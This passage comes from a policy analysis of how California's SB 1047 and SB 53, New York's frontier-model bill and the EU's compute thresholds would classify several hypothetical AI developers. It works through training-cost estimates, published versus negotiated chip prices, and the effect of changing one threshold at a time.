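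That price is uncertain because it depends on which chips are counted. At the chip speeds used earlier for SB 1047, the run would take about 37 million hours on Nvidia B200 chips and cost $80 million at $2.16 an hour. On H100 chips it would take about 84 million hours and cost $152 million at $1.80 an hour. SB 1047 referred to average market prices of "cloud compute" without naming a chip. The natural reading is that this meant the price of the chips the developer used, and on that reading the model is exempt. If a court had instead used an average across old and new chips, the price could have passed $100 million.

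New York's June text, in the State Senate version that passed, used average *published* prices. Customers who commit to millions of hours often negotiate discounts, so they may pay less than the published average. If the published average were above $2.70 an hour, this run would have cost more than $100 million for legal purposes, whatever the company paid.

Past spending wouldn't have changed the result for this model. If the company had earlier trained a frontier model for $150 million, it would already have been a large developer. But the June duties applied to frontier models, and a second model that cost $80 million wasn't one.

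The low-cost trainer is exempt only where a model must meet both a compute test and a cost test to be covered. New York ended that exemption when it adopted California's definition.

### Changing one choice at a time

If the Commission raised its threshold to 10^26, the mid-scale developer's model would no longer be presumed to pose systemic risk. A fine-tuner that used 4 × 10^25 and didn't know the original model's compute would still become a provider, because the fallback threshold would rise only to 3.3 × 10^25.

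Lowering SB 53's threshold to 10^25 would affect two developers. The mid-scale developer would have the full duties, and the fine-tuner would become a frontier developer through its own compute alone. The start-up would stay in the lower tier. To move it up, California would need an alternative to the revenue test, such as $100 million spent on training. The low-cost trainer with $40 million in revenue would meet neither test and keep its light duties.

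If SB 53 included New York's old distillation clause, it would cover the giant's small model. An independent distiller with low revenue would at most join the lower tier, because the $500 million revenue test would still apply. The independent distiller is the only developer with no frontier duties under any of the six definitions as written, unless its private training data takes it over the EU's threshold or the Commission designates its model.
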